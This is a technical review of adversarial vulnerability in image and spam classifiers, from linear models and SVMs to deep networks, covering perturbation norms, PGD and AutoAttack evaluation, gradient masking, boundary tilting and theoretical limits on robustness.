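# Adversarial Vulnerability Across Model Classes, from Linear Models to Vision Transformers

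## What is being compared and how vulnerability is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph "panda" or "gibbon". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. In the best-known case, the image network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with high confidence after a change too faint to see. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this example.

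Most of the research concerns deep neural networks, but the problem was known earlier in linear models. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradients to evade both support vector machines and neural networks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that an attacker without the target model can work out the evasion on a substitute classifier fitted to similar data. The subject became widely known in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported the weakness in deep image networks. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues listed logistic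 regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines among the vulnerable models.

Many vulnerable models might share one weakness, or they might have different weaknesses with similar effects. They may also differ in how vulnerable they are. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* whether model classes form a hierarchy, with some fundamentally harder to attack than others. A model class here is a family of classifiers that share a functional form and a way of fitting it to data.

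### How the model classes reach a decision

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored training examples closest to the input and takes their majority label. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether pixel 40 is brighter than 0.3, and a tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. A kernel machine, such as a support vector machine, measures the similarity K between the input x and each training example xᵢ, then sums the similarities with learned weights αᵢ: f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). A Gaussian process also uses similarities to the training examples, but it returns a probability distribution over outputs, so each prediction comes with an uncertainty.

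A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image, layer after layer, and classifies the resulting features. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, using weights it computes from the patches. Generative classifiers model what the inputs of each class look like and choose the class under which the input is most probable. Bayesian classifiers average the predictions of many plausible parameter settings instead of relying on one.

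Some designs depart from the usual artificial neuron. A capsule network groups neurons into vectors that represent parts of an object and their poses, and classifies the object by how well the parts fit together as a whole. The neurons in a spiking network exchange discrete pulses over time, and the network picks the class whose output neuron responds most strongly. A binarized network restricts its weights and activations to two values, usually +1 and −1. Other designs add a front end of filters modelled on the retina or visual cortex to an ordinary network, which makes the decision.

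### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker without limits could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm, which says how to measure the change. Take an image of four grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two ways of altering it:

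| Norm | What it measures | Change A: (+0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Change B: (+0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features altered | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | summed size of the changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| L2 | straight-line length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Change A is the smaller of the two in L0 and L1 and the larger in L2 and L-infinity, so the choice of norm determines which attacks count as small. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. These budgets are far from equivalent, since shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

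The minimal perturbation of an input is the smallest change that makes a given model misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, so it can be calculated from the minimal perturbations. Suppose five test images have minimal L-infinity perturbations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2, where the 0 belongs to an image that the model misclassifies even when unaltered. The model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered inputs, is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at a budget of 0.1.

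Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget, and the ranking of two models can reverse as the budget changes. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places under L2 when the budget was changed from its usual value. A ranking of model classes at a single budget may also change at other budgets.

### Attacks and certificates

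A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its parameters and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or a substitute model trained by the attacker. An adaptive attack is designed for the specific model or defence being tested. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation and give very little weight to tests without them, because existing attacks were designed for existing defences.

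The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how each pixel affects it. For an L-infinity budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

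where y is the correct label, α the step size and Π a projection that pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In words: nudge every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss, clip, repeat. The attacker usually restarts from several random points.

Mądry and colleagues also used the attack to train models. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on worst-case perturbed inputs, which PGD generates anew during training; some versions also include the original inputs. The protection is largely specific to the perturbation budget used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a convolutional network with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The network had 72.98% robust accuracy at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2.

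An evaluator can get PGD's settings wrong, especially the step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they use. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

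Those corrections were all downward because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may have missed an example that is there. For a single input, a successful attack also gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

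A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a model's decision on a given input. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Bounds this close are rare for neural networks, because verifying even modest ones often takes too much computation. A certificate also covers only the inputs for which it has been computed.

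### When the gradients mislead

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It can arise unintentionally. For example, multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. But the network now assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to its chosen class, the usual loss becomes flat, and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model appears robust. Croce and Hein designed one of their two losses to be unaffected by such rescaling, and on one CIFAR-10 defence, changing the loss lowered measured robust accuracy from 89.48% to 0.00%.

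Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference relied on gradients of this kind. They distinguish gradients that a non-differentiable step has destroyed, gradients that randomness has blurred, and gradients that vanish or explode over a very long computation. They also describe warning signs:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
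- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an unlimited budget still leaves some inputs unbroken;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget brings no more successes.

The absence of these signs proves little about whether a defense obfuscates gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

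AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that adds a spare class for each real class and counts a prediction of the spare as a prediction of the real class. AutoAttack pushes an image away from its true class, but the model then tends to predict the matching spare class, which still counts as correct. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both the true class and its spare.

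This matters more when comparing model classes than when comparing two neural networks. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot move the input. A tree's resistance to PGD is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

### What a fair comparison has to match

The models should be trained on the same data and attacked under the same norm and budgets. Equal attack strength is harder to achieve because the same attack can be strong against one class and useless against another. Each class needs the best attack available for it and a check that does not depend on gradients. For example, Yadav and colleagues followed their white-box attacks on kernel machines with a black-box attack that estimates its search direction using only the model's outputs.

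Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, criticized earlier studies for comparing a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million, trained on different data with different recipes. A gap measured this way could come from size or training rather than architecture. The gap also depends on the perturbation budget. In their own ImageNet test, the two models had nearly equal clean accuracy, and the transformer's accuracy under attack was 22.1% against 17.8% for the convolutional network at a budget of 0.001, but both scored zero at 4/255.

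Clean accuracy is the easiest condition to neglect. A classifier that labels every Fashion-MNIST image a shirt has a clean accuracy of 10%, because one test image in ten is a shirt. Its robust accuracy is also 10% at any budget, because no change to the image can alter its answer. Durgule's ordinary convolutional network reached 91.61% on clean images and 0% at a budget of 0.1. The classifier that always answers "shirt" therefore has the higher robust accuracy at that budget, and it loses no accuracy under attack. Real cases are less extreme, but a model that has learned little often responds little to its input, and this is easy to mistake for robustness.

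A common remedy is to attack only the inputs that a model classifies correctly, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count. However, a classifier that labels every image "shirt" would still appear perfectly robust, because it classifies every shirt correctly and no attack changes its output. This method also gives each model its own test set, and the weaker model's set may contain only easy images. Yadav and colleagues improved on this by comparing minimal perturbations image by image on 388 images that all their models classified correctly. This comparison still requires the models to have similar overall clean accuracy.

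### Causes in the data and causes in the model

Explanations of adversarial examples fall into two families. Data-level explanations attribute vulnerability to the data or the task. One version is that the data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation, and that a model trained only for accuracy will use them, whatever its form. If so, every accurate model fitted to the same data should be vulnerable, and changing the data should change the vulnerability of all of them. Architecture-specific explanations attribute vulnerability to a model's form or fitting procedure. If they are right, equally accurate models should differ in vulnerability on the same data, some classes may not be vulnerable, and changing a model but not the data should change its vulnerability. Both kinds of explanation can be true, each accounting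 for part of the effect.

Different model classes can be vulnerable for different reasons, so finding that many are vulnerable does not show that the data is the cause. Suppose that a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree all misclassify the same 784-pixel image after an L-infinity change of 0.05. In the linear classifier, 784 tiny shifts may have added up to a large change in the total. The nearest-neighbour classifier may have a mislabelled training image close by. In the tree, one pixel's value may have been just beside a threshold. Deleting the mislabelled image would fix the nearest-neighbour classifier's error but barely move the tree's threshold. Transfer, where adversarial examples made against one model also cause errors in another, is better evidence of a common cause than vulnerability alone, but it is not proof.

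Evidence against a purely data-level account can be more decisive than evidence for it. Such an account applies to every accurate model, so a single model class that is both accurate and robust would refute it for that dataset, norm and budget. The robustness would have to be certified, or at least have withstood adaptive attacks, and the accuracy would have to be real as well. Adversarially trained networks are an awkward case. Durgule's model trained at a budget of 0.2 kept 68.24% robust accuracy at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 84.43%, against 91.61% for the ordinary network. A defender of the data-level view can answer that the training stopped the network from using non-robust features, and that this lowered its accuracy. A robust class that matched the best ordinary models on clean inputs, after ordinary training on the same data, would rule out that answer. Even then, those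 features in the data could still be what makes the other classes fail.

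## Theory: how linear classifiers are fooled

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the minimal perturbation exactly, without running an attack or looking for a certificate. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the class. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, regardless of the original input. To reverse the decision, an attacker has to move the score by at least |f(x)|.

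How far a given budget can move the score depends on the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*. This is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. A budget of ε therefore moves the score by at most ε‖w‖*, and

minimal perturbation = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

An attack of size ε can change a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the dual norm of its weights w. For an L-infinity attack, the dual norm is the L1 norm, because the attacker shifts every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the effects add up to ε Σ|wᵢ|. For an L2 attack, it is the L2 norm, and the best change points along w. For an L1 attack, it is the L-infinity norm, because the attacker gains most by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The formula ignores that pixels cannot be darker than black or lighter than white, which makes some real attacks a little harder.

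A linear classifier whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01 might give a 784-pixel image a score of 0.5. The L1 norm of the weights is 7.84, so changing each pixel by 0.5/7.84, or about 0.064, in the direction that lowers the score reverses the decision. That is about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.064 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.064 × 0.01 × √784, or about 0.018. The directed change is √784, or 28, times as effective.

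Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for L2 changes. In a random direction, the distance to a linear boundary is on the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of features. An attacker who can search a random subspace of m dimensions needs about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, so the factor falls to about 10 when m is only 1% of d.

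### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early speculation had attributed the vulnerability to their extreme nonlinearity. If an input has n features and the average size of a weight is m, an L-infinity change of ε can move a linear score by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of features, so in a large enough input many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. On this view, deep networks have the same weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

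If this hypothesis is right, an attack designed for linear models should also work on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which is a single PGD step of size ε. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, this is the strongest possible L-infinity attack. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, the method caused error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units. The hypothesis also suggests that attacks transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights.

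Radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, resisted the same attack better. A shallow RBF network had an error rate of 55.4%, and its confidence in its wrong answers was low. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that making a model easy to train conflicts with making it resist attack. RBF units generalize poorly, and deeper networks with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack had high error even on their training data.

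The RBF result is better evidence of low confidence on adversarial examples than of robustness. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed test set, and a single-step attack on a nonlinear model may miss adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension leaves out the original score, which also grows with the number of features. If the image in the example above is enlarged from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and the weights stay at 0.01, the effect of the attack grows 51-fold, but so does the score, from 0.5 to 25.5, so the attacker still needs to change each pixel by 0.064. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines (SVMs) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at both sizes. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%,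 and a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel made each misclassify 99% of the test digits.

This objection works for enlarged images because neighbouring pixels repeat the same information. If the features are independent, the terms of the original score partly cancel, and the score grows only with the square root of the number of features, d. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) analysed such data in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* and found that an L2 attacker needed to change the input by only about 1/√d of its length to flip half of the labels. Adding features therefore makes a linear model easier to fool, but only if the features are not redundant.

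Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100×100-pixel image, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to shift every pixel on the right by 0.5, which turns black into mid-grey, and by then a person could not tell the class either. Random sign noise of the same size would still be about 71 times less effective, since 5,000 pixels matter and √5,000 is about 71. A large gap between directed and random changes therefore does not prove that a classifier is vulnerable.

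Their own explanation is that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose inputs have two features. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is noise between −0.001 and 0.001. A classifier with weights (1, 0) makes no errors, and every input is at distance 1 from its boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 100) also makes no errors, because the noise moves its score by at most 0.1, but changing the second feature by about 0.01 reverses its decision. The data hardly vary in that direction, so ordinary test inputs do not reveal the problem.

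Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the deviation angle. This is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line that joins the average inputs, or centroids, of the two classes. That line is the weight direction of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer average. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), they show that for two classes of equal size, the average distance from the training inputs to the boundary is

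½ × (distance between the centroids) × cos(deviation angle)

with misclassified inputs counted as negative distances. As the angle approaches 90°, the average distance approaches zero.

They then varied the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights, in SVMs that separated 3s from 7s. From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the deviation angle rose from about 4° to about 83°, and the weights went from looking like an average 3 minus an average 7 to looking like noise. By the formula above, the average distance to the boundary fell to about an eighth of its initial value. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so some of the tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting.

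Preprocessing had an even larger effect. Whitening rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, which amplifies directions in which they originally varied very little. An SVM trained on whitened digits had a test error of 1.5% and a deviation angle of about 90°, and changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it. That last figure is partly an artefact of rounding errors, which whitening had magnified. Even so, this SVM was more accurate but far more fragile than the one with 2.7% error on the same digits, and the data alone cannot explain that difference.

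The true rule may point in a different direction from the nearest-centroid classifier, so the nearest-centroid direction is not always the right standard. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro assume that a true linear rule exists and count only attacks that leave its score unchanged. Such attacks can exploit only the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true weights, so a perfectly aligned classifier has no adversarial examples in any number of dimensions. Under their assumptions, however, no method can align the weights perfectly from limited data, so some vulnerability remains even after the best possible fit, though it shrinks as the data grow.

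### Regularization and the choice of norm

Regularization makes a linear classifier more robust by changing the direction of its weights. Smaller weights alone do not help, since halving w and b halves both the score and the dual norm and leaves the boundary where it was. Tanay and Griffin explain that when the weights are large, the usual losses penalize almost only the misclassified training inputs, so training tilts the boundary to fit the last few of them. When the weights are small, every input contributes to the loss in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and training maximizes the average distance.

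Different penalties favour different weights, and so protect against different attacks. The table compares the weights from the worked example with a sparser set that has the same L2 norm, 0.28. Both sets give a score of 0.5.

| Weights | Minimal L-infinity change | Minimal L2 change | Minimal L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 of size 0.01 | 0.064 | 1.79 | 50 |
| 49 of size 0.04, the rest zero | 0.255 | 1.79 | 12.5 |

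Concentrating the weights on fewer pixels makes the classifier four times as robust in L-infinity and a quarter as robust in L1, but doesn't change its robustness in L2. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also reports that, for linear models in general, sparse weights are associated with robustness to L-infinity attacks but not to L2 attacks.

An L1 penalty pushes many weights to zero, which protects against L-infinity attacks. An L-infinity penalty evens the weights out and protects against L1 attacks, while an L2 penalty protects against L2 attacks. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) base these pairings on a theorem by Xu and colleagues. Under mild conditions, training an SVM on worst-case changes whose total size is limited is equivalent to training it on unaltered data with a penalty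 on the dual norm of the weights. Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on spam and malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter as few words or keywords as possible. As the theory predicts, the SVM with the L-infinity penalty lost performance most slowly as the number of alterations grew.

The best penalty also depends on the attack budget. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data. Against L-infinity attacks, an L1 penalty beat an L2 penalty when data were scarce and the budget was large. As the budget grew, the best penalty moved smoothly from L2 to L1.

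### Adversarial training and weight decay

Weight decay is another name for a penalty on the size of the weights. For a linear model, adversarial training comes close to being the same thing. Logistic regression minimizes the average of ζ(y·f(x)), where y is +1 or −1 and ζ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a loss that is close to zero for confident correct answers. The worst L-infinity change lowers y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the two methods minimize

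- adversarial training: ζ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁)
- L1 weight decay: ζ(y·f(x)) + λ‖w‖₁

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The only difference in form is whether the penalty is inside the loss or outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in having it inside, because it can fade once the model classifies an input with a wide margin, whereas weight decay never stops. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, replied that this works only for small budgets. With a large ε, few inputs ever reach such a margin, and the penalty does not fade.

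In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) found a similar link in models that predict a number instead of a class. On data from 442 diabetes patients, L-infinity adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty. They also proved that above a certain budget, adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero, so the model ignores its input, like the classifier that always predicts "shirt".

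Galloway and colleagues compared the methods on 3s and 7s, using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25. The undefended baseline, from Goodfellow and colleagues, had an error rate of 99% under attack and 1.6% on clean digits. L2 weight decay, with starting weights taken from the difference between the average digits, gave 59% under attack and 4% on clean digits. Adversarial training lowered the error under attack to about 29%, with a clean error of about 4%, and a very strong L1 penalty lowered it to 25%. But changing around 20 well-chosen pixels reduced the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy. The undefended model resisted that attack, and the model with L2 weight decay did reasonably well against both attacks. The dual norm explains the reversal. Training against L-infinity changes concentrates the weights on a few pixels, and an attacker who can alter a few pixels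 freely can target those.

### From linear to nonlinear models

Close to an input, a smooth nonlinear classifier behaves like a linear one, with its gradient in place of the weights. The smallest perturbation that changes its decision then has size roughly |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*, where f is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes. This estimate is good only if the gradient stays nearly constant up to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that their √d result still holds for boundaries with little curvature, and its predictions closely matched measurements on deep image networks. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows cross-sections near a data point in which the boundary is highly curved.

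The linear theory therefore explains well why deep networks withstand random noise yet fail under much smaller directed changes, but it explains less well why the boundary is so close to the data. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of boundary tilting, caused by overfitting. Their evidence was mainly that the changes that fool GoogLeNet look like noise, as do those that fool an overfitted linear model. This resemblance is suggestive at best, and they did not know how to regularize deep networks well enough to test the idea. The whitening experiment shows one difficulty, which is that a penalty on weights controls robustness to pixel changes only if the weights act on the pixels directly, and most of a deep network's weights do not.

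Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can keep its output constant around each training input and change it in between, whereas a linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere. On MNIST, Galloway and colleagues' adversarially trained linear model classified about 71% of digits correctly at a budget of 0.25, with only two digits to tell apart. The network with the proved lower bound of 93.32% on accuracy distinguishes all ten digits at a larger budget of 0.3. Much of the linear model's weakness on these digits must therefore come from its form and not from the data.

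## Theory: limits that apply to every classifier

The smallest perturbation that fools a linear classifier depends on its weights, so another classifier may be more robust on the same data. But some theorems limit the robustness of every classifier. Most rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, which means that almost every point lies close to any set that holds even a small share of the probability.

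### Why errors are never far away

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. A point's height above the equator is also typically about 1/√n in size, whichever point we choose as the pole. In 500 dimensions, this height roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator.

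Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere and that its errors form a cap around the pole. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap reaches down to a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, about 0.10 from the nearest error, and 99% of points are within about 0.21 of an error. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches down only to a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 from it.

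A cap is the best arrangement of errors for the defender because, by the isoperimetric inequality, no other set with the same share of the sphere is farther from the remaining points on average. Therefore, if a classifier errs on 1% of this sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces take the place of caps for data with a Gaussian distribution.

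Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved and tested this limit in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their two classes were concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. Less accurate snapshots of three networks, with one to eight hidden layers, all came close to the theoretical limit for their error rates.

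On this dataset, the only way to gain much robustness is to make far fewer errors. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to fewer than two in a million. The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, which one of the three networks could become. That network squares its hidden units, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 axes have suitable lengths. It reached such a solution when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on one million, 325 of the 500 axes had the wrong length. Its estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰, because the effects of the wrong lengths cancel for almost every input, and adversarial examples are found among the exceptions.

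Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a similar limit could explain fragility on MNIST. They constructed an error region containing 1% of the digits, and the average L2 distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. The distance could be this large because handwritten digits vary mostly along a few directions, and a boundary can cut across one of them. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The network's error rate alone therefore does not explain its fragility.

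### Bounds for images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a generator, a function that turns d random Gaussian numbers into an image. They assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving its input by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. Concentration holds for the Gaussian inputs, and smoothness carries it over to the images. If a classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, then a change of size η can flip its answer on at least this share of them:

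1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, the guaranteed share is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length is about √d, a change of 2L is small compared with that length whenever d is large and L is not. The formula does not depend on the classifier's form. The argument also covers pairs of classifiers. If two of them disagree on 1% of images, the guaranteed share for a change that flips both answers is only two percentage points lower. Transfer between very different models could therefore follow from the data alone.

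In practice, this bound is loose. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, it implies that changes of at most 10% of an average image's length can flip the answer on a quarter of images. The attack used by Fawzi and colleagues needed changes of only 0.02% for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which are 500 and 50 times smaller than the bound.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that the bound applies to human vision too, so it cannot explain why small changes fool networks but not people. Fawzi and colleagues agree that it applies to human vision, but reply that if people really are robust, then no smooth generator with very many inputs can describe natural images. Another problem is that the theorem counts every change that flips the answer, including one that turns an image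 of one class into a genuine image of another, where a perfect classifier should change its answer.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generator. Their images are points in a cube with n pixel values between 0 and 1, and the classifier may divide the cube in any way. For a class c, they need only the peak density U_c, which is how crowded the class is at its most crowded point compared with an even spread over the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer with probability at least

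1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The bound depends on the data through U_c and does not depend on the model class. If a class of 784-pixel images fills the cube evenly, U_c is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%, although opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart. If the class instead fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.5, U_c is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3. The guarantee for real images therefore depends on how spread out their classes are, which nobody knows how to measure exactly. For L-infinity changes, the theorem usually guarantees nothing, and a better proof could not strengthen it much, because Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the bound.

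Shafahi and colleagues proved that Tanay and Griffin's point about enlarged digits holds for every classifier. If each MNIST pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the best achievable L2 robustness grows by a factor of b, as does the image's L2 norm. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56×56 pixels, which has about as many dimensions. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's more varied images have lower peak densities, so the best achievable robustness is lower. This is plausible, but attacking particular networks cannot establish the limit for all classifiers.

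### How far apart the classes are

If images of different classes were nearly identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes).

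| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget, even when the budget on MNIST is 0.3.

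A classifier can be both accurate and robust if different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets. This is compatible with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because classes can be far apart when each fills only a tiny part of the cube.

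The proof uses every possible image in each class, whereas the measurements cover a finite sample. A finite sample in many dimensions is almost always well separated, even when there is nothing to learn. If 10,000 images of random noise, each with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, were labeled by coin toss, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value. This gap is over four times the separation of CIFAR-10, yet no classifier could beat guessing on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on unseen data, though they expect close pairs from different classes to be rare.

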